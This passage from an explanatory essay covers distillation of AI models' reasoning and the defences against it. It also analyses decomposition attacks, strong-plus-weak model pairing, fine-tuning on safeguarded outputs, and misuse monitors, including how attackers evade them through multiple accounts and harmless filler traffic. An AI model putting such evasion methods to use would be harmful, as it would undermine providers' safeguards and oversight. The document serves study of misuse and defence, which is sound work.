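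In these cases the prompts look like ordinary use because they come from ordinary users. A lab that buys transcripts sends no queries, so the provider has no lab account to limit or ban. The practice may also harm the people who wrote the prompts. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data in the relayed traffic, and in one case live login details for a Russian government database.

### What OpenAI and the US agencies allege

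OpenAI had been complaining about distillation since early 2025. In a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

In September OpenAI described a campaign to collect its models' hidden reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July, saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and fully disrupted the operation on 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The company fixed the weakness the campaign exploited and said other developers' models had it too.

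OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article includes no reply. OpenAI's accusation is harder to assess than Anthropic's because Anthropic at least described the kinds of evidence it used.

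In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say that the companies spread requests over several providers, switch automatically when one route is blocked, and save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

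### Billions of tokens and an exact copy

By the counting bound given earlier, copying a model with a trillion 8-bit weights exactly takes at least 480 billion tokens. Ten billion tokens would be about 2% of that. The agencies' figure also covers six companies and several American models, so the share for any one company copying any one model would be smaller.

Anthropic's figures from September are closer to the bound. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of output, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 63% of the bound. With longer answers, the total could exceed the bound, and Alibaba would still be far from having Claude's weights, because the bound assumes that every token carries as much information as possible. No known attack comes close to that.

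Alibaba did not need Claude's weights because, according to Anthropic, it used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which it could build and run itself. A distiller can also stop collecting examples when more of them no longer improve the results. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models would total only 8 billion tokens if they averaged 10,000 tokens each.

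### Defences and their measured effect

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more precise claim that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The claim therefore covers hidden reasoning, and distillers can still collect ordinary answers and train on them.

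A distiller who loses 90% of the data may also lose much less than 90% of the improvement, because the first examples probably teach a student model more than the last ones. If all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had yielded full reasoning, cutting them by 90% to 99% would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million, still more than DeepSeek used to distil R1. Anthropic's own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

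许 describes three layers of defence. The first restricts access to the hidden reasoning, mainly through preserved thinking, which limits what API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can change in an ongoing conversation. The second consists of two classifiers that look for and block attempts to extract reasoning. The third deters repeated attempts through tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of starting an attack.

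The third layer adjusts query limits for each account, which is more promising than a uniform cap. A customer who has triggered no alarms keeps a generous allowance, while the provider reduces it for an account that keeps probing. A distiller can still start again with a new account, so the measure works only as well as the provider can recognise accounts that belong together or make new ones hard to get. Anthropic now requires some suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those that fail.

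The defenses against copying also burden honest customers. Some developers had to update their software because of preserved thinking. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than one harmless request in a thousand, so a customer who sends 670 requests can expect less than one mistake. A company that sends a million could have up to a thousand harmless requests blocked, and would have to pay for them.

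Turning away distillers has also cost Anthropic meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, the company says. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Distillers are paying customers, so a provider that does nothing earns more in the short run, and distillers can move to whichever company does the least to stop them. According to Anthropic's September account, Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its employees considered less well protected.

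OpenAI also uses several layers of defense, including training the model to resist distillation, screening its outputs and investigating coordinated campaigns, according to its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) adds that six AI models acted as the attackers, and that OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week, taking down whole networks at once.

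If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, a distiller would need an average of 500 attempts for each success, compared with about two before. Collecting a million pieces of reasoning would take about 500 million attempts. A distiller would need far fewer if some techniques worked much better than others, because it could find those and reuse them. In one case Anthropic investigated, a lab sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. The average success rate therefore matters less than how soon a provider notices the search and blocks the techniques that work. Searching for a dependable technique is much like searching for a universal jailbreak.

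O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all. Customers pay for those tokens, and the reasoning often gives the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following instructions. Customers who see only a summary may notice later, perhaps after the agent has done damage. The objection is strongest for companies that let agents work unattended for long periods. A provider could partly meet it by showing the full reasoning to customers whose identity it has checked, though each of them would then have access worth stealing or reselling.

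### Altering what distillers receive

A provider can send a suspected distiller answers that are less useful as training data, instead of blocking its account. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this, advising companies to "subtly alter responses" so that suspected distillers gain less from their campaigns. A blocked distiller knows immediately that it needs a new account, but one that doesn't notice the altered answers may keep paying for poor data.

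The same agencies report, however, that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality tests to detect such countermeasures. Programming and mathematics, two of the skills most in demand, are also among the easiest to check, because a distiller can run the code or compare the final answer with a known one. A provider would have to produce answers that pass these checks but still train the student model badly. It would also have to be very sure that a customer was a distiller, since an honest customer might use the altered code.

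*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that leaves the teacher's final answers mostly correct while making its reasoning less useful to a student. The provider keeps a small stand-in for the student. At each step it estimates how much worse the stand-in would become at a chosen task if it were trained on each possible next token. It then adjusts the token's logit:

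new logit = old logit + λ × estimated damage

The number λ sets how much a token's damage raises its logit. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.8, so the second has a 45% chance of being chosen. If λ is 0.5, and the first token would do no damage while the second would do damage of 1, the second token's logit rises to 2.3 and its chance to 57%. A token with a very low logit would remain unlikely, which keeps the text sensible. In the researchers' tests on mathematics, students trained on the altered reasoning did worse than students trained on ordinary reasoning from an equally accurate teacher.

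The teacher also becomes less accurate as λ rises, so the provider has to decide how much accuracy to give up. The provider doesn't have to identify distillers, because every customer can receive the same slightly altered text, but honest customers then get less accurate answers too. The protection also depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real student, which the provider can't inspect. Companies that already hide their models' reasoning would have to apply the method to summaries and answers, which leave less room for changes.

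### How much distillation contributes

The best-known evidence against distillation is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and ability, the imitations closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style, and the researchers concluded that developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

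Student models now start from much stronger base models than they did in 2023. Their teachers also write out long reasoning, so students can imitate a method as well as a tone. The data sets are far larger too. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, together they would hold about 2,000 times as many tokens as the largest 2023 data set. The later campaigns also concentrated on the skills the companies wanted, and even in 2023 imitation worked much better on tasks that the data covered well. The 2023 result is still a reason to distrust a distilled model's polished answers on subjects its developer did not target.

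American agencies now consider distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil (CNAS, 2026). It sees this as especially dangerous now that AI is beginning to speed up AI research.

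The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how much the companies valued the data, but a developer can spend heavily on something that adds only a little. Some details are also hard to reconcile. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1, so those models could have contributed only to later versions. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and query without an account.

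After Anthropic's first accusations, AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the issue is complex and that the core question is how much distillation improves performance. He also points out that some prominent early research on reasoning models built on Google's Gemini, so the accused companies are not the only ones to have trained on a competitor's outputs. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recommends that policymakers find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions.

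The American companies have an interest in the answer. If Chinese models are good mainly because of distillation, their success isn't evidence that US limits on chip exports have failed. Anthropic, which supports those limits, made this argument in February and added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The claim may still be true, and the company's comparison of full reasoning with summaries is evidence that access to a strong teacher matters. But that comparison is between two ways of learning from Claude, so it doesn't measure how much Claude contributed to Qwen. Measuring that would require training the same Qwen model with and without Claude's data, which only Alibaba can do.

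On the available evidence, distillation probably contributes a great deal to particular skills, such as programming with tools, and helps a company catch up quickly after a rival's release. It is much less likely to explain the whole performance of the Chinese models. The student model needs expensive pretraining before it can learn from the teacher's reasoning, and its developer still has to design the rest of the training. Alibaba also used Claude to help research model architecture and build reinforcement learning environments. This is ordinary use of a capable assistant, and it could speed up a lab's work even if none of the answers became training data.

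### What stolen weights would add

A thief who copied Claude's weights would have the whole model at once, including skills that no distiller had thought to ask about. The thief would not need to train a student model, and the copy would be identical to the original. None of the defences described above would apply. The thief could read the hidden reasoning, because their own computer would produce it, and could remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

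Access to the weights also provides everything distillation offers. Someone with the weights can generate any number of examples to train a smaller student model, with full reasoning and the logits for every token, paying only for computing. A distiller needs new accounts and new data each time the teacher model improves. A thief would also need to steal the new version or develop the stolen one further, but the provider couldn't take the stolen version back.

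The difference is largest for models that a company doesn't offer to the public. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the general public can access. It doesn't claim that either model is especially resistant to distillation. Restricting access stops distillers who rely on fraudulent ordinary accounts, but someone who could get into the company's computers and copy the weights wouldn't need an account.

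## Combining permitted answers into a forbidden capability

Refusals, classifiers and bans for flagged queries all work only if some query or answer looks harmful. An attacker can sometimes evade them with a decomposition attack, which divides a forbidden task into harmless questions and combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives a real case. The man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than asking directly how to build a bomb. The case shows how ordinary such queries look, but it is little evidence of how much a model can help, because a search engine could probably have told him the same.

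### How much an answer gives away

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the help by how much the attacker's beliefs change. Take a forbidden question with one correct answer. If the attacker gives that answer a probability of p₀ before querying the model and p₁ afterwards, then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

An attacker who starts by guessing among four options (p₀ = 0.25) and ends up 90% sure (p₁ = 0.9) has gained 1.15, using natural logarithms, compared with 1.39 for complete certainty. Multiplying by p₁ keeps the measure low when the attacker still knows almost nothing. Of two ninefold rises, one from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as only 0.02, while one from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 1.98. The measure captures marginal risk, because an answer the attacker already knew counts as zero.

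The team had small models attack a larger one, with a filter checking every question and answer. It compared decomposition with PAIR, a jailbreak that keeps rewording the forbidden question. The table gives average results for biology questions, with about six exchanges per attack. The last column assumes the provider bans an account at its tenth flag.

| Attacking model and method | Leakage | Flags per attack | Forbidden questions attacked per account |
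|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, decomposition | 0.95 | 0.34 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B, jailbreak | 0.43 | 1.15 | 9 |
| Llama 8B, decomposition | 0.59 | 0.03 | 333 |
| Llama 8B, jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.13 | 77 |

Decomposition leaked about twice as much and raised far fewer flags. Its lead was smaller in chemistry, and with Mistral it could have been due to chance.

### From leakage to a query budget

Suppose a provider could guarantee that no single answer leaks more than ε on average. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage from *k* answers is then at most

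kε + a term for the dependence between answers

The second term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already knows. In that case, a provider that wants to keep total leakage below *L* can allow L/ε answers.

For example, the provider may want to stop an attacker who starts at 25% from getting past 50% on average. That allows a total leakage of 0.5 × log 2, or 0.347. If each answer leaks at most 0.01, the budget is 34 answers. But an attacker with five accounts gets 170 answers, which raises the bound to 1.7. Complete certainty would take only 1.39, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

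The dependence term can also make the budget ineffective. Suppose a secret digit is the last digit of the sum of two other digits, both random. Knowing one of them doesn't help an attacker guess the secret, but an attacker who knows both can work it out. If two answers each reveal one of these digits, both answers pass a leakage limit of zero. A forbidden task split into complementary parts may work in much the same way, and then a limit on each answer protects very little.

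### What the limit costs honest users

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that would enforce such a limit. The service returns the real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns nothing useful, where

t = ε / the most that any single answer could leak

If the worst answer could leak 0.2 and the limit is 0.01, *t* is 5%. Honest users whose questions go through the mechanism also get only 5% of the usefulness they otherwise would.

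If the provider raises the query limit from 34 to 1,000 but keeps the total at 0.347, it has to cut ε to 0.000347, and *t* falls to 0.17%. The user can still expect about 1.7 real answers in total, the same as with 34 queries. Few providers would run such a service, and to do the calculation they would also need to know what every possible attacker already believes.

Another theorem shows that any mechanism that meets the leakage limit can keep its answers useful only if what the honest user wants to know is largely separate from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answers make an attacker more confident of something harmless. The answers therefore become less useful mainly for people such as biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary questions are close to the forbidden ones.

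### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Attackers can also combine models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weak ones that often complied. In one test, the models had to write a working program with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded, because it refused. Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2% of cases. When Claude did the difficult but harmless part and Llama did the easy but harmful part, they succeeded in 43% of cases. When Llama did both parts, it succeeded in only 3%, so the gain came from Claude's work and not from splitting the task.

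Claude's size made little difference. The smallest version, Haiku, reached 39% with the same partner. The tasks were artificial and GPT-4 judged the programs, but a few wrong judgements could not explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

Later tests used harder questions. In 2025, Brown and colleagues assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models got wrong and well-guarded models refused to answer. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the best of four jailbreaks. With decomposition, a small open model used GPT-5's answers to get 50.6% right. The real gain is smaller than the difference between these scores, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decomposition did no better than the best jailbreak.

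Each attack could make at most 12 calls to the strong model, so all 50 questions took no more than 600 calls. An account limited to 50 requests a minute could send them in 12 minutes. Refusals still had some value because they forced the attacker to use decomposition, a less accurate method. On harmless questions, which the strong model would answer whole, decomposition lowered accuracy.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, asked whether better models make this worse. They compared a real model with an ideal one that had learned its training data perfectly, and proved that the chance of a forbidden result from *k* combined answers differs between the two by at most

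√(kΔ/2)

where Δ measures how far the real model's answers are from the ideal ones. If Δ is 0.01, the difference for five answers is at most 0.16. However, Δ is for a whole answer. If each of 500 tokens contributes 0.01, Δ is 5 and the bound is 3.5, which is no restriction on a probability. The theorem therefore says little about long answers.

Their experiment is more informative. They split each of 600 harmful aims into five questions and varied only the model that answered. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, a panel of AI judges often rated the combined answers from larger models as more helpful. The models answered about 90% of the questions without even a partial refusal.

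### Training an open model on harmless answers

In all of these attacks, the attacker has to query the strong model again for each new task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, removed that need. They collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 5,000 harmless chemistry questions, leaving out anything directly useful for weapons. They used the answers to fine-tune open models whose refusals others had already removed, and then tested the models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The main result is

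share of the gap closed = (F − W) / (S − W)

*W* is the open model's score before training, *F* is its score after training, and *S* is the strong model's score without its safeguards. If *W* were 1, *F* 1.8 and *S* 3, training would have closed 40% of the gap between *W* and *S*.

Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8% of the gap and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B closed 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on the open model's own answers, helped little or made the model worse. Further experiments with the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed what the gain depends on:

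| Source of the training data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, harmless questions from more distant sciences | 7% to 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, harmless questions from the closest field | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safeguards, harmful questions | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, harmless questions | 71.1% |

Safeguards that keep harmful answers out of the training data therefore reduce the attacker's gain by about a third. Switching to a stronger guarded model more than made up for this. (The last row still measures the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not to Opus 4.) With more data, some tasks kept improving up to 10,000 examples, while others stopped improving at 500.

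The team also tried a version of Claude protected by Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers. It refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions, which would have made it useless to chemists. They then changed how they chose harmless questions and obtained 4,035 usable answers, which closed 49.0% of the gap. A comparable data set from an unguarded model closed 47.2%.

These percentages are based on scores from another AI model and don't measure the ability to make a weapon. The scoring model agreed with human experts in 88% of comparisons, while always choosing the longer answer would have matched them in 72%. But the model caught only about half of the mistakes researchers planted in good answers, and a single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure.

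The main data set contained 9.7 million tokens, which would cost $97 at an assumed $10 per million. Fine-tuning is also cheap, since removing refusals from a model of this size cost under $200 in 2023. At 50 requests a minute, one account could send the 5,000 questions in under two hours, whereas the distillation campaigns against Claude took millions of exchanges. Any rate limit strict enough to stop a collection this small would be too strict for ordinary customers.

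This attack combines both kinds of access. The attacker holds the weights of a weak model and collects answers from a strong one. The strong model's provider can limit, watch or ban the attacker only during this collection. Afterward, the attacker runs the improved model privately and needs no further queries. The same Llama weights became more dangerous when Claude Opus 4 came out, so the marginal risk of published weights depends partly on which closed models other companies release later. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could reserve some scientific abilities for vetted customers, which would make access depend on who the customer is instead of how many queries they send.

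### Monitoring one user's history

A monitor that reads a user's earlier queries is more likely to recognise the parts of a divided task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the monitor's catch rate is of little use without its false alarm rate, because a provider can tolerate blocking only a small share of harmless traffic.

Brown and colleagues measured monitors by the chance that they score a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard filter scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its score on those parts to 0.76. They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries and had a larger model judge them together, which raised the larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still increase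 the false alarm rate by mixing in many harmless queries.

Magnet (Isak and Dressman, 2026) is a monitor that tracks what a user has obtained across all sessions. Experts list the components of each kind of attack, and the monitor records which ones the model has given the user. It raises an alarm when the user has enough of them. Adding harmless sessions doesn't erase the record. Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% when each session was judged separately.

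Magnet's reported scores imply that about 95% of its alarms were correct. If half of the test cases were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless users. At that rate, only about one alarm in 48 would be correct on a service where one user in a thousand is an attacker. Magnet also misses attacks that no expert has listed, and it assumes that each attacker uses one account.

Liao and colleagues' monitor searches a bank of past queries for those that seem to serve the same hidden purpose, and passes them to a classifier. A classifier based on Qwen3-8B caught 52% of harmful cases when given one related query and 74% when given five. With five, 91% of its alarms were correct. Finding the related queries became much harder when the bank contained similar queries from unrelated tasks. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could also evade the search by using several accounts.

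### When the queries come from many accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this problem. The monitor groups similar activity from all accounts as it arrives, and has a language model examine a group only when enough suspicion has built up. It adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The team tested it on hacking exercises that an AI agent had split among accounts, with the exercises hidden in 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic.

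| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

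Comparing accounts helps, but false alarms remain a problem. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones means refusing 400. Attacks are probably much rarer than this on a real service. An attack also counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker has already obtained useful answers.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied distillation instead of harmful requests, but the statistical problem is similar. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts whose questions shifted together caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that looked at each account separately caught almost none. In these tests, however, attackers held at least 14% of the monitored accounts. When they held 2.5% or less,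 Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

A bound in the same paper explains part of the difficulty. Suppose that a group of honest users behaves exactly like the attackers in a share π of weeks. A monitor with a false alarm rate of α can then catch the attackers at most

α / π

of the time. If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1%, the monitor can catch at most a tenth of attacks. Decomposition attacks aim for exactly this resemblance, since each part is a question that an honest user might ask.

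If the attackers' behaviour differs slightly from everyone else's, the provider can collect evidence until the difference becomes clear. This works better against distillation, which takes months, than against a divided task that needs only a dozen answers, because the attacker may finish the divided task before the evidence is strong enough.

### Whether dividing the task takes an expert

An attacker who knows a subject well enough to divide a forbidden task into the right questions may need little help answering them. Jones and colleagues accept this, and say that combining models matters only if the attacker couldn't produce the result alone or wants to automate the work.

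Experiments with weak models suggest that dividing a task takes less knowledge than completing it. In the cross-account study, Brown and colleagues gave difficult hacking exercises to the open model gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of them by itself. When it directed copies of GPT-5.2 that never saw the whole task, it solved 37% to 40%. In the 2025 benchmark, training a small model on 700 examples of how to divide harmless questions raised its success rate with OpenAI's o3 from 52.0% to 68.8%. The researchers attribute this to better division, because the training did not make the small model generally more capable.

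A weak model is only a rough substitute for an inexperienced person. Success was also easy to recognise in these tasks, because a program can check the solution to a hacking exercise and the biology questions were multiple choice. A novice in a laboratory has no such help, and may not notice that one of the combined answers is wrong. In Isak and Dressman's experiments, experts had divided the tasks in advance, so the results are little evidence of how novices would do. With Kaunismaa and colleagues' method, the attacker doesn't have to divide the task but still has to judge whether the trained model's instructions are right.

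Experts can still gain speed and scale. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues cite a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets. The attackers knew how to divide the work into tasks that looked like routine security checks, and they used the model to do more of it. Anthropic recognised the campaign by linking evidence from separate sessions, which it could not have done if the attackers had run an equally capable model on their own machines.
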